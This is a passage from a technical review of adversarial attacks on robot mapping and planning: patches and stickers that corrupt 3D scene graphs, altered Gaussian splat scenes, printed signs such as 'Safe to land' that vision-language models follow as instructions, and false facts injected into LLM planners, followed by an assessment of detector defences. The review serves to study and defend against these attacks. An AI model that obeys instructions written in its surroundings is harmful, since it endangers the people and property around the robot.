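With cameras at 2, 4 and 6 metres, the weights are 6, 3 and 2, so the nearest camera outweighs the other two combined. This makes sense for ordinary errors, since a close camera captures more detail. But printed patches also tend to work best at close range, where a camera's weight is highest.

The last step joins neighbouring faces with the same label into an object, which becomes a node. The program then computes most of the node's attributes and all of its relations from the geometry. These include the object's volume, its room, which objects hide it from a given camera, and whether it is larger than its neighbours. A false object would get all of these automatically, so a poster that the detector mislabels as a refrigerator would have a parent room, a position and a size.

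A false object detected from a flat poster might be recognizable by its size, because the poster has almost no volume. A pattern on the side of a real cupboard would avoid this mismatch because the cupboard has volume.

### What voting corrects

Armeni and colleagues measured how much each vote improved average precision (AP) in buildings that nobody had attacked:

| Method | AP on panoramas | AP on the 3D mesh |
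|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN with a few views or a simple vote | 0.079 | 0.222 |
| With the vote within each panorama | 0.160 | 0.306 |
| With both votes | 0.485 | 0.409 |

In one set of images, Mask R-CNN labeled trees outside a window as potted plants and also detected a vase in a painting and a bed reflected in a mirror as real objects. Voting within panoramas removed the potted plants, and voting across panoramas removed the vase and the bed.

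The painted vase is a flat picture that creates a false object, much like an appearing attack, though nobody designed it to fool a detector from several positions. It is unclear how well the votes would work against a false object on a bare wall. The published formula for the panorama vote gives no weight to views in which the detector finds nothing, so no other label would compete with the false one. However, the examples suggest that the full program does count such views in some way.

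Armeni and colleagues also had people check the results for a small part of their 572 buildings. This raised AP from 0.389 to 0.97 and took about three hours and 18 minutes per building, compared with nearly 13 hours for labelling the images entirely by hand. A person who looked at the patterned poster would probably delete the refrigerator. However, Armeni and colleagues do not consider this check essential, and a robot that maps a building as it moves could not practically wait three hours for it.

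The benefit of voting depends on whether the views fail independently. Suppose each view has a 30% chance of giving an object one particular false label, and a simple majority decides:

| Number of views | False label wins if the views fail independently | False label wins if they all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 30% |
| 25 | 2% | 30% |

Blur, reflections and awkward framing tend to affect only some views, and they often cause different wrong labels, which splits the votes for false labels. An attacker who uses expectation over transformation optimises one pattern for many views, which pushes the failures towards the last column. Yuan and Zhang cite several newer methods, including PGA and 3DGAA, that use a 3D reconstruction to optimise a pattern for many viewpoints.

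In one study, printed patches often fooled a classifier from 1 to 3 metres away but almost never at steep angles from close up. If the same were true of a detector, a robot that circled the object closely could collect enough correct labels to outvote the false ones, while a robot that only passed along a corridor might collect mostly false labels.

### Hydra: labels fused while the robot moves

*Hydra* (Hughes, Chang and Carlone, 2022) presents a system that builds the graph in real time. In its tests on real buildings, the segmentation network HRNet labelled every pixel of the camera image. HRNet uses no region proposals or NMS, so attacks on those steps do not apply. An attacker instead has to change the class scores of many pixels. This is possible with methods such as Dense Adversary Generation, which Xie and colleagues designed for segmentation networks as well as detectors.

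Hydra uses depth data to place the labelled pixels in a grid of small cubes, called voxels, within 8 metres of the robot. For each voxel it updates the probabilities of the labels by Bayesian inference. With two possible labels, the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(observation | refrigerator) / P(observation | wall)

Suppose the odds of "refrigerator" against "wall" start at 1 to 1, and each image in which the network mislabels the poster multiplies them by four. After five such images the odds are 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1. Hydra is designed to process five images per second, so this would take about one second. This calculation assumes the images are independent evidence, but five images taken within a second from almost the same place are not. The map could then assign a wrong label a probability close to 1 because of a single repeated error.

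Hydra next converts the voxels into a mesh and groups nearby points that have the same label. Each group becomes an object with a centre and a bounding box. As the robot moves on, the mesh leaves the 8-metre window and enters the full scene graph.

The graph keeps much less information about uncertainty than the voxels do. In *Yggdrasil*, Akhavan, Bartoli and colleagues (2026) examined a graph that Hydra built of a simulated office. The graph's format allows only one label per node, so a node labeled "refrigerator" would look the same whether that label narrowly beat "wall" or had odds of 1,024 to 1.

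A later visit may not remove a false node. Hydra merges a new object with an old one if they overlap and have the same label, and otherwise adds a new node. If the robot first labels a cupboard "refrigerator" and later labels it correctly, both nodes would remain in the same place.

### What loop closure can and cannot correct

A robot's estimate of its position drifts as it moves. When the robot recognises a place it has visited before (loop closure), it can correct the drift. Hydra then adjusts the robot's path, the mesh, the objects and the rooms together. It also keeps a copy of the graph with the overlapping nodes unmerged, so that it can undo the correction if the match turns out to be wrong.

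These corrections change only positions. If the graph contains a false refrigerator, loop closure moves it to a more accurate location but does not check whether its label is correct.

False labels could also interfere with place recognition. Hydra describes the robot's surroundings partly by counting nearby objects of each kind. An office might have six chairs, two desks and a printer, and a poster could add one refrigerator to the count. If the poster stays in place between two visits, the counts still match. An attacker would do more harm by removing the poster between visits, or by hanging copies in two similar corridors so that the corridors seem to be the same place.

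Such an attack would still have to pass further checks. Besides objects, Hydra compares the layout of free space and the appearance of the images. It then tries to align the two views geometrically, first with visual features and, if that fails, with the objects. A later optimisation step can reject matches that do not fit the rest of the map. One false object would therefore probably not cause a false loop closure, but several in a consistent arrangement might.

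*Foundations of Spatial Perception for Robotics* (Hughes, Chang and colleagues, 2023) added labels for rooms, which a neural network infers from the labels of the objects inside. If a detector falsely reports a refrigerator in an office, the network might therefore label the office a kitchen, though it may give the desks and the printer enough weight to prevent this. Hughes and colleagues designed the network for ordinary scenes, not for attacks.

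Hydra's published accuracy is weak evidence of how well it resists false labels. When Hydra was given the robot's true path, 80% to 100% of the objects matched those in a reference graph built by an older offline program. In the simulated scenes, both graphs used the correct pixel labels that came with the dataset. In the real buildings, a false label from the segmentation network could appear in both graphs and count as a match.

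Other parts of the graph can be unreliable without an attack. In the simulated office, Akhavan and colleagues found that 126 of the 215 objects had some of their geometry outside their own boxes. A monitor that treated such mismatches as signs of tampering would flag more than half of the objects.

### ConceptGraphs: descriptions in free text

Hydra chooses labels from a fixed list, while *ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023) builds graphs whose nodes carry descriptions in ordinary language. SAM, a segmentation model, outlines regions without naming them. CLIP, a model trained on images and text, then turns each region into a vector that a program can compare with the vectors of words.

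For each new region, the program looks for an existing object in the same place. It adds two scores, each between 0 and 1:

similarity = (cosine of the two vectors / 2 + 1/2) + share of the new points that lie close to the object

ConceptGraphs adds a region to the object with the highest total similarity if that total exceeds 1.1, and otherwise creates a new object. If a pattern changed a chair's CLIP embedding so much that the cosine similarity fell to 0, but 90% of the points still matched, the total would be 0.5 for the cosine plus 0.9 for the points, or 1.4. ConceptGraphs would therefore add the misleading view to the chair. A changed label would usually alter the existing object in ConceptGraphs, whereas in Hydra it would create a second one.

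The program then averages the vectors over all n views so far:

f_new = (n · f_old + f_view) / (n + 1)

In a toy example, the vector (1, 0) represents the correct label and (0, 1) the false one. Views where the adversarial pattern works produce the false vector, and the rest produce the correct one. If the pattern works in two of ten views, the average is (0.8, 0.2), which is still close to the correct label. If it works in six, the average is (0.4, 0.6), which is closer to the false label.

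The program describes the objects after it has processed all the images. For each object, it selects up to ten views that contributed the most usable 3D points. LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, captions each view, and GPT-4 combines the captions into one description and a short tag. The selected views tend to show the object large and unobstructed, so an attacker's pattern on the object would be easy to see in them.

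GPT-4 is instructed to treat an object that several captions mention as probably correct, and to mark the object "invalid" if the captions are unrelated and do not repeat. This is a sensible way to handle unreliable captions, but an attacker could exploit it. A pattern that produced the same false caption in most views could create a false label. To get a real object marked invalid, which would have much the same effect as a hiding attack, the pattern only needs to produce different nonsense in each view.

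False descriptions can also lead to false relations. ConceptGraphs uses the overlap of 3D boxes to choose which pairs of objects to connect. GPT-4 then names each relation from the objects' captions and positions, without access to the images. It can add relations such as "sheets of paper may be recycled in a trash can". If a false caption labeled a laundry basket as a trash can, GPT-4 could relate it to nearby papers in the same way.

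Even without an attack, human judges accepted only 71% of the node descriptions on average, and between 65% and 78% in individual scenes. Most of the errors came from LLaVA. The judges accepted 88% of the relations.

In a simulated demonstration, a robot using ConceptGraphs removed objects from its map when it no longer observed them and added new ones. Such updates would remove a false object after the attacker took the pattern away, but while the pattern remained, the robot would probably observe it again.

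### Where the three systems keep their doubts

| System | Where it combines labels | When it can revise them | What uncertainty it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armeni and colleagues | On panorama pixels, then on mesh faces | During the votes and any human check | Confidence scores weight the panorama vote, and each object ends with one class |
| Hydra | In voxels within 8 metres of the robot | While the voxels remain in that window | Probabilities in the voxels, one label per node in the office graph |
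| ConceptGraphs | In an average vector, then in a summary of up to ten captions | With each new view, but the caption comes only at the end | Occasional wording such as "or possibly a ceramic bowl", without a probability |

In all three, an object's position is easier to correct than its label. Rotondi and colleagues describe this as a general problem in their 2026 survey, writing that current systems treat consistency as almost entirely geometric. Few check whether an object's description, attributes and relations agree from one observation to the next, or record how uncertain each of these is. Most keep a single estimate of the state of the world.

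Newer systems often keep the same structure but use better components. Many now use a language or tagging model to suggest which objects are present, an open-vocabulary detector such as GroundingDINO to find them, and SAM to outline them. An error at an early stage passes to the next and can produce duplicate, fragmented or missing nodes, and the relations depend on those nodes. Using more varied models could make it harder for one pattern to fool every stage, but an attack may only need to fool the first if each stage accepts the previous one's output without checking it.

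Some systems avoid part of the problem by starting from a point cloud already divided into objects. Researchers often evaluate relation prediction methods this way, so the results exclude errors in finding and separating the objects, much as predicate classification results do for single images.

### Altering the reconstruction itself

An attacker with access to the stored 3D scene could change it directly, without putting a pattern in the building. Researchers have tested this on 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, partly transparent coloured blobs that a program can render from any viewpoint. Some 3D scene graphs use such a reconstruction instead of a mesh.

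Each blob can change colour with the viewing direction. The usual method, spherical harmonics, stores 27 numbers per blob, 9 for each colour channel, so that reflections look realistic. These numbers can also make an object look normal from one side and quite different from another.

Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, used this in an attack called CLOAK. They trained a splat scene on 210 computer-generated images of a car. The car looked normal in 110 images, had the texture of a road in 80 overhead views, and showed a stop sign in 20 views from behind. YOLOv8 detected the car in 80 of the 110 normal views but missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views.

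The miss rate rose from 27% to 97.5%, but the change in viewpoint may explain part of the increase. Cars look different from above, and the study gives no detection rate for a normal car in the same overhead views.

A second attack, DAGGER, needs access to the finished scene file and the detector. It applies projected gradient descent (PGD) to the blobs instead of the pixels. At each step, the attacker renders the scene and uses the gradient of the detector's loss to adjust the blobs' properties. Hull and colleagues changed only the colours of one object. After 11 steps, Faster R-CNN labelled a car "person" with a confidence above 70%. They also made it label a stop sign "tv", "train" and "bird". These are individual examples, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

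The same group's next attack needs no access to the detector. In *ComplicitSplat*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker downloads a publicly shared scene, alters it and redistributes it. The attacker renders the scene from chosen angles, edits those images with an image generator, and retrains the scene to match them. Because the colours change smoothly with viewing direction, the edits would also show up in neighbouring views, so the attacker also trains on unaltered images from the other angles.

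Hull and colleagues report that the attack worked on several versions of YOLO, Faster R-CNN and DETR, both in computer-generated scenes and in scenes reconstructed from photographs of real objects. It kept 97.5% of its effectiveness against one defence and 93.9% against another. The researchers had to rebuild both defences from their descriptions because neither had public code. All tests were digital, and the study did not cover a printed version of the attack.

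This attack matters for a robot that builds its own map only if someone can change the stored reconstruction. It is more relevant to shared scenes, which people often distribute without the original photographs, so a buyer or user has nothing to compare the scene with.

An attack visible from only a few angles may also fail when a program builds a scene graph from many renders. For example, if the attack affected only the overhead views of the CLOAK scene, the program could still use the other views to add the car to the graph. Hull and colleagues tested detectors on individual views and did not build a graph.

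### The evidence on complete systems

As of October 2026, no published study appears to measure an attack on a complete 3D scene graph system, from the camera to the finished graph. The attacks on relations by Zhao and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues used single images. A recent or little-known study may exist, but the current evidence that complete systems are vulnerable comes from results for their parts and for similar kinds of map.

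The closest result is from *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies a household robot that stores object labels in a voxel map. A misleading sticker caused the system to write a false label into the map, and the robot reused the label without rechecking it.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) studied models that draw road maps from a car's cameras. Its attack, MIRAGE, searches for realistic changes to the scene. It suppressed 57.7% of road-boundary detections in recorded driving data and could also add false boundaries. The researchers then copied the main features of MIRAGE's patterns in chalk on a closed road, and the map changed in the intended direction. This is physical evidence that a pattern can corrupt a map, but the map contained road boundaries rather than a graph of objects.

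In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), several robots learned a shared map, and an attacker replaced an interesting part of the scene with an ordinary object. The false object appeared in the learned map until the researchers added their defence. The attacker supplied false data directly and so did not need to fool a detector.

*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) examined attacks on place recognition, which is used for loop closure. The main experiments digitally altered the numbers that describe an image, so they don't show whether an object in the building could have the same effect.

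The evidence differs for each step by which a printed pattern could corrupt a graph:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The pattern fools a detector through a camera | Measured many times |
| One pattern works from many positions | Measured, with large differences between distances and angles |
| The false label survives voting, Bayesian updates or averaging | Inferred from the published rules |
| The false label creates false relations | Measured for single images, inferred for 3D graphs |
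| The false object changes a room's label or causes a false loop closure | Inferred, and less certain because other objects and checks could prevent it |
| The false label stays after the robot leaves | Measured in a voxel map, inferred for scene graphs |

The third step is the main gap, and researchers could test it with existing tools. Hydra's code is public, so a team could use it to map the same rooms along the same path once with a computed pattern, once with a shuffled version of that pattern, and once with no pattern. They would need to count false nodes in all three maps, because nearly three in ten ConceptGraphs descriptions were wrong without any attack. They should also revisit the rooms after removing the pattern to measure how long the false nodes remain.

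## How a corrupted map changes what a robot does

A false label in a 3D scene graph has no effect until the robot uses it. Perception software writes labels into the map, a planner reads them and chooses a sequence of actions, and a controller turns each action into movement. The planner may use a label long after the camera recorded the image it came from, and the label is often its only information about the object.

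### From a false node to a wrong action

Rotondi and colleagues credit SayPlan, a 2023 system, with first showing that a large language model can use a 3D scene graph to plan tasks given in everyday language. SayPlan gives the model the graph as structured text listing rooms, objects and the connections between them. The model searches the graph in several rounds for the parts relevant to the task and produces a high-level plan. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm then turns the plan into a route the robot can follow.

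Suppose someone asks the robot to put the milk in the refrigerator. The real refrigerator is in the kitchen, but a pattern on an office cupboard has caused the map to include a second "refrigerator" node there. If the robot is already in the office, the language model might well choose that one. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the shortest route to the cupboard, and the controller opens the door and puts the milk inside, even though every step after the false label has worked as designed.

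If the false node came from a poster instead of a cupboard, the plan would fail when the robot tried to open the poster. The robot would have made a wasted trip but would still be holding the milk. An attack can therefore change a plan without achieving the result the attacker wanted.

The graph of a large building can also produce more text than the language model can take in, so some later systems retrieve only the part that seems relevant. If the real refrigerator were labeled "wardrobe", a search for refrigerators might miss it and give the planner only the false one.

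This example is inferred from SayPlan's design, not from a measured attack. Rotondi and colleagues note that researchers rarely quantify how perception errors affect a robot's behaviour, because most studies measure graph quality and task success separately.

### A word on a sticker

A typographic attack uses a written word to make a model mislabel an object. It works on models such as CLIP, which ConceptGraphs uses to describe objects, because they represent images and text in the same vector space. A photograph of the word "cup" can therefore match the text "cup" about as well as a photograph of a real cup does. An attacker can make the label with just a pen or a printer, without computing gradients.

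In *Not What You Asked For* (May 2026), Ali Iranmanesh and Peng Liu followed such an error from the camera image to the robot's gripper. They used HomeRobot, a benchmark in the Habitat simulator in which a robot must find an object, pick it up, carry it elsewhere and put it down. A detector called DETIC outlines each object and locates it in 3D. CLIP then compares the outlined region with the name of the target object. If their cosine similarity exceeds 0.28, the region counts as the goal, whatever label DETIC gave it. The program stores the label in a voxel map with 5-centimetre cells, and the planner works from that map.

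The researchers put a sticker with the goal object's name on a surface along the robot's expected path, closer to the robot's starting point than the real object was. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%). In 37 of the 40, it took the sticker. In the other three, it took a knife in front of the sticker, because the word was visible in the background of the knife's image region.

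A stricter threshold would not have helped, because a sticker with the right word scored about the same as a real goal. Any threshold that rejected the sticker would also reject the object the robot was supposed to fetch. In the episodes without stickers that the researchers inspected, real goals scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. In the 19 episodes where the attack failed, the sticker never passed the threshold, which Iranmanesh and Liu attribute to the viewing angle, obstructions and how much of the sticker was visible.

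The 67.8% comes from only 59 of the benchmark's 1,199 episodes. Without any attack, the robot completed just 10 episodes and failed only at the final placement in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu excluded the rest because they could not have separated the sticker's effect from the robot's ordinary failures. This is a sound way to isolate the cause, but the result describes the episodes that this robot handles best. In 860 of the excluded episodes, it never found the object.

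The researchers also made the robot vulnerable by adding a CLIP step to represent newer systems that match images with text. The original HomeRobot uses only DETIC, which is not susceptible to written words. The study is therefore evidence about designs that let a CLIP score overrule a detector, not about HomeRobot as published. The researchers report that a typographic attack also misled EmbCLIP, an existing navigation agent, but give no success rate.

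The outcome is also not clearly a physical failure. The simulator lets the robot pick up anything close enough and does not model contact, whereas a real gripper might fail to lift a sticker off a table. The robot delivered the wrong item in only seven of the 40 successful attacks. In the other 33, it carried the wrong item to the destination but failed to put it down, just as it had failed to put down the correct object.

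The false label persisted after the sticker left the robot's view. In several episodes the robot registered the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then returned to the stored position to pick it up. However, the researchers had left the sticker in place, and it was back in view when the robot reached for it. The experiment therefore does not show what the robot would have done if the table had been empty.

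### Making CLIP less sensitive to text

One remedy leaves CLIP unchanged and alters the text it compares with the image. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, train a single artificial word that goes in front of every class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a (prefix) dog". CLIP calculates the probability of class i from the cosine similarity between the image x and the text w_i:

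p(i) = exp(cos(w_i, x) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(w_j, x) / τ)

Here τ is a constant that controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose a dog wears a tag with the word "mouse". The similarities are 0.26 for "dog" and 0.29 for "mouse", and τ is 0.01. With only these two classes, "mouse" gets a probability of 95%. If the prefix lowers the similarity for "mouse" to 0.25 and leaves "dog" at 0.26, "dog" gets 73%.

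The training loss has two parts. One penalises wrong answers on images with a false word added, and the other, with three times the weight, penalises any change in CLIP's answers on clean images. The prefix raised average accuracy from 34.59% to 44.20% across ten datasets with words added by computer. On photographs of real objects with written tags, accuracy rose from 46.82% to 64.52%. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 61.55% to 60.91%.

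The added words had lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the ten datasets, and the prefix recovered fewer than 10 of those points. The prefix did better on real tags, which are closer to what a robot would encounter. It also works with detectors that use CLIP's text encoder. With one of these, RegionCLIP, it raised average precision under attack by 16 points on COCO.

*Dyslexify* (2025) instead changes how CLIP processes images. It locates the components that respond to written text and suppresses them when the model runs, without retraining. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, these are a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between regions of the image. A robot using the modified model might have trouble with tasks that depend on text, such as telling apart two jars that differ only in their labels.

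Iranmanesh and Liu did not test either remedy on their robot, and they argue that a better encoder would not be enough. Both remedies reduce these errors but don't eliminate them, and the robot may need only one error to store a false label. If a remedy lowered the chance of a false match to 5% per image and the robot took 20 images of the sticker, at least one image would produce a false match 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming independent errors. A classifier's average error rate therefore understates the risk for a map that stores false labels.

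### Signs that give instructions

A sign can also influence a robot's decision without going through a map. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied robots that choose their next action using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together. Such a model may treat words in the scene as instructions.

The attacker first uses a language model to suggest short phrases and tries them on the target model. A search then combines phrases and colours, keeps the most successful combinations and tries similar ones to find improvements. The attack is black-box, but the attacker must know the instructions the robot's designer gave the target model and be able to query it many times.

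For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues placed one small robotic vehicle in front of another, so that the correct command was to stop. They printed the optimised signs and put them either on the vehicle in front or beside it. The figures show how often the model returned the command to proceed:

| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle in front | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
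| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case, the sign read "PROCEED ONWARD". GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the vehicle and the risk of a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

The printed signs and the camera were real, but the score counts the model's answers to photographs, not collisions. The researchers removed the objects carrying the signs for the comparison without an attack, so the table cannot show how a blank sign or one with harmless text would have affected the answers. This probably matters little for GPT-4o because the difference is so large, but it matters more for InternVL. GPT-4o has since had several successors.

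Burbano and colleagues tested the full sequence from image to movement only in simulation. A drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and landing on one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when neither had a sign, but when the debris-covered roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

The wording and colours of the signs both affected how often they misled the model. In still images of a similar landing task, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 25.5% of the time when the signs had suitable phrases in plain colours, 72.8% when the researchers also optimised the colours, and 6.3% when the colours were optimised but the words were poorly chosen.

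Another CHAI test comes closer to corrupting a map. CloudTrack, a drone system, uses the open-vocabulary detector GroundingDINO to find candidate objects and a vision-language model to check which one matches a description. The words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car made the system identify the car as the police car it was looking for. Across a set of simulated images, such attacks succeeded about 92% of the time with either model. Some scene-graph systems use similar components, so such a sign might give a node a false description, though CHAI did not test this.

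### False facts in the planner's text

In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (August), Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that false information has already reached the planner and study what happens next. They are not the Liu and Wang who designed the vehicle camouflage. The planner receives the user's instruction and a text description of the surroundings, which covers objects, spatial relations, possible actions and feedback from earlier steps. The attacker changes a few facts in this description without changing the instruction, the planner or the controller. In one example, the user asked for bread and the robot picked up a tomato.

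The researchers tested the attack in three simulated settings. ProgPrompt writes household plans in the form of programs, VoxPoser plans the movements of a robot arm, and AI2-THOR provides rooms with objects that a robot can handle. They counted how often the plan adopted the attacker's goal and how often the robot then achieved it:

| Setting | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: plan / result | GPT-5.6-luna: plan / result | Qwen-3.6-Plus: plan / result |
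|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt | 100.0% / 47.1% | 98.2% / 63.6% | 91.1% / 44.4% |
| VoxPoser | 97.4% / 42.1% | 91.4% / 41.4% | 100.0% / 48.4% |
| AI2-THOR | 100.0% / 48.1% | 47.6% / 34.3% | 100.0% / 50.5% |

In eight of the nine cases, the false facts changed more than 90% of the plans, but in most, the robot achieved the attacker's goal only about half as often. Plans failed because they lacked a necessary step, or because the robot could not reach an object or perform an action on it. The figures of 89.32% and 43.69% in the paper's abstract are the largest leads over competing attacks, not success rates.

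All the rates in the table exclude tasks that the robot failed without an attack. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro with VoxPoser, that left only about a quarter of the tasks. The exclusion also means that poor performance on the original tasks cannot explain the gap. The robot often failed to carry out the attacker's version of tasks it had completed without an attack.

False facts also changed plans more often than open commands did. In AI2-THOR, false facts changed 47.6% of GPT-5.6-luna's plans, while a competing instruction inserted into the same text changed 6.7%. In a further test, however, the share of changed plans fell from 100% to 12.5% when the false information was in an unsuitable part of the description, and to 37.5% when the altered entries did not support one another.

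This may be an obstacle for an attacker who can only change what the camera sees and cannot edit the planner's text directly. But a scene-graph program often derives an object's relations from its label and position, so one false label could produce several consistent entries. Liu and colleagues tested neither possibility, since their study included no camera attack and none of its three settings used a 3D scene graph.

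The researchers also demonstrated the attack on a real humanoid robot, which left its assigned route and walked towards a computer. The robot's planner received no images. They wrote both the accurate and false descriptions of the room by hand, so the demonstration shows only that false text can lead to a wrong physical movement.

Multiplying the 67.8% from the household study by these rates would not give a valid estimate of the risk of the whole chain, because the robots and tasks differ and the 67.8% already includes the robot picking up the wrong object.

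### Checks that could interrupt the chain

These studies suggest several checks but test none of them.

One defense, proposed by Iranmanesh and Liu, is to run the classifier on a new image just before the robot grasps an object. This should catch a false label if the attacker has since removed the sticker. In their own successful attacks, though, the sticker was still visible at that moment, so the same CLIP model would probably have made the same mistake. The second check would be more useful if it used different evidence. DETIC had already labeled each region, but the program discarded those labels in favor of CLIP's when the two disagreed. The depth data could also show that a supposed cup was flat.

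They also suggest storing a label only after the robot has confirmed it from several angles or distances. This could stop a sticker that is legible from only one side, but it would also delay correct labels. If a real cup passes the threshold in 80% of views, it passes in three views in a row only 51% of the time. Finally, they propose detecting printed text in the image region and requiring further evidence before storing the label. Many ordinary packages carry the name of their contents, so a kitchen robot would often need that evidence.

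The map could also record the provenance of each label, including which model produced it, from which images and when, and whether text was in view. A planner could treat a label from one distant image more cautiously than one from 20 varied views. If someone later discovered a misleading sticker, the operator could find and delete every label that depended on it. But provenance does not establish that a label is true. Liu and colleagues assume that the false facts come from a component that normally supplies such facts, so their provenance records would look normal. They leave provenance tracking to future work.

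Labels could also expire. A simple rule halves the confidence c in a label after every interval h without a new confirmation:

c(t) = c₀ · 2^(−t/h)

If a label starts with a confidence of 0.9 and a half-life of 10 minutes, its confidence falls below 0.5 after about eight and a half minutes. That would have made no difference in the household study, where the robot returned to the sticker within seconds. A much shorter half-life would make the robot drop real objects from its map whenever it left a room. The half-life could depend on the object, since a refrigerator moves less often than a cup, but then a false refrigerator would also last longer. Rotondi and colleagues list the gradual removal of unconfirmed objects among the field's open problems. Expiry also fails if later observations keep confirming the false label, which can happen when a sticker stays on the table and the robot passes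 it again.

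## Defences for detectors and how well they hold

Researchers protect detectors in four main ways. They train the model on attacked images, erase suspicious regions before detection, use procedures with proven guarantees, or check whether the detected objects make sense together. An operator can combine any of these with extra sensors or a defence against misleading text. Backdoors are a separate problem, which the feature swap on scene-graph models could identify but not remove.

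Training detectors to resist attacks has given the best results so far against attackers who know the defence. A Faster R-CNN trained with a 2025 method kept an average precision (AP) of 60.2 against a clothing pattern that lowered an ordinary Faster R-CNN to 0.2. This is still far below its AP of 92.5 without an attack. The method is also not yet readily available for YOLO detectors.

### Why old attacks are a weak test

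Suppose a filter erases any image region with a roughness above 0.5, and all published patches have a roughness of about 0.8. The filter then stops every one of them. An attacker who knows about the filter can add a term to the loss used to compute the patch p:

minimise L_attack(p) + c · max(0, roughness(p) − 0.5)

The added term is zero for any patch with a roughness of 0.5 or less, so the search favours patches smooth enough to pass the filter. Such a patch may fool the detector less often than a rough one. The defender needs to know how much less often, and testing the old patches doesn't measure this.

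An attack designed this way is called adaptive. Even a good adaptive attack gives only an upper limit on robustness. If a detector has an AP of 77 under one attack, its AP under the worst possible attack is 77 or lower. A proof of robustness gives a lower limit.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, describe a real case much like the filter. The LGS defence smooths regions where pixel values change abruptly, and attackers could bypass it by making the patch smoother. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, also attacked LGS adaptively (this is not the team behind the RAP attack). Under their patch, Faster R-CNN did worse with LGS than with no defence, with an AP of 24.1 compared with 37.3.

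An adaptive test can also overstate how well a defence works. Some defences contain a step with no usable gradient or change their output at random, so gradient-based attacks may fail even though an effective patch exists. A careful tester replaces that step with a smooth approximation and averages over the randomness, much as expectation over transformation averages over camera views.

Comparing a white-box attack with a transfer attack can reveal a faulty test. The white-box attacker has more information, so their patch should do at least as much damage as one computed on another model. This held in Li and colleagues' tests, where a patch computed on their hardened Faster R-CNN lowered its AP to 77.6, while patches from two other hardened detectors left it at 80.7 and 83.1.

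### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the worst altered version of each image instead of the normal one:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack such as PGD, and the outer minimisation is the usual training step. The program alters a batch of images to fool the current model, updates the model on those images, then repeats both steps with the updated model.

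With a detector, the attack can raise either the label term or the box term of the loss. Suppose three versions of the junction image give these losses:

| Image | Label loss | Box loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Altered to raise the label loss | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Altered to raise the box loss | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A detector trained only on images altered to cause false labels learns to resist those labels, but not changes that move a pedestrian's box on to the pavement. Training on images altered to increase the total loss does not fully solve this, because the gradients of the classification and localisation losses can conflict. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) therefore generates one altered image against each of these losses and trains on whichever image gives the higher total loss.

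According to Li and colleagues, adversarial training only works on a detector if its backbone has already been adversarially trained as an image classifier. Such backbones exist for ResNet-50, which Faster R-CNN can use. Li and colleagues left YOLO models out of their tests because they could find no adversarially trained versions of YOLO's custom backbones.

The PBCAT method trains detectors on two kinds of alteration at once. One is a patch, added to each object in a training image with 50% probability. The program places the patch at a random position near the middle of the object's box, since a fixed position would reveal where the box is. For a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the patch would be about 30 pixels square.

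The program then divides the patch into 64 squares and calculates the average gradient in each. It keeps the 32 squares with the largest average gradients, where changes affect the loss most. Pixels in these squares can change by up to 64 on the scale from 0 to 255. The other alteration changes pixels across the whole image by up to 4.

Finding the best patch position by trial and error would be slow because an image can contain many objects. With ten objects, ten trial positions and ten attack steps, one earlier method would need 200 passes through the network for each training step. PBCAT needs only one pass, because it gets the gradients for both the pixels and the parameters from the same backward pass. Training a Faster R-CNN on eight graphics cards took 44 hours with PBCAT, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD, an earlier method that uses only faint changes.

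Li and colleagues compared these methods with defences that filter or erase patches. They attacked each defence adaptively with the printed patch of Thys and colleagues (AdvPatch) and with two patterns that cover a person's clothes (AdvTexture and AdvCaT). The figures are AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Defence | Photographs, no attack | AdvPatch | Rendered scenes, no attack | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
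|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC (erases patches) | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi (erases patches) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| NAPGuard (erases patches) | 96.1 | 47.0 | 81.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Zhang and Wang's training | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

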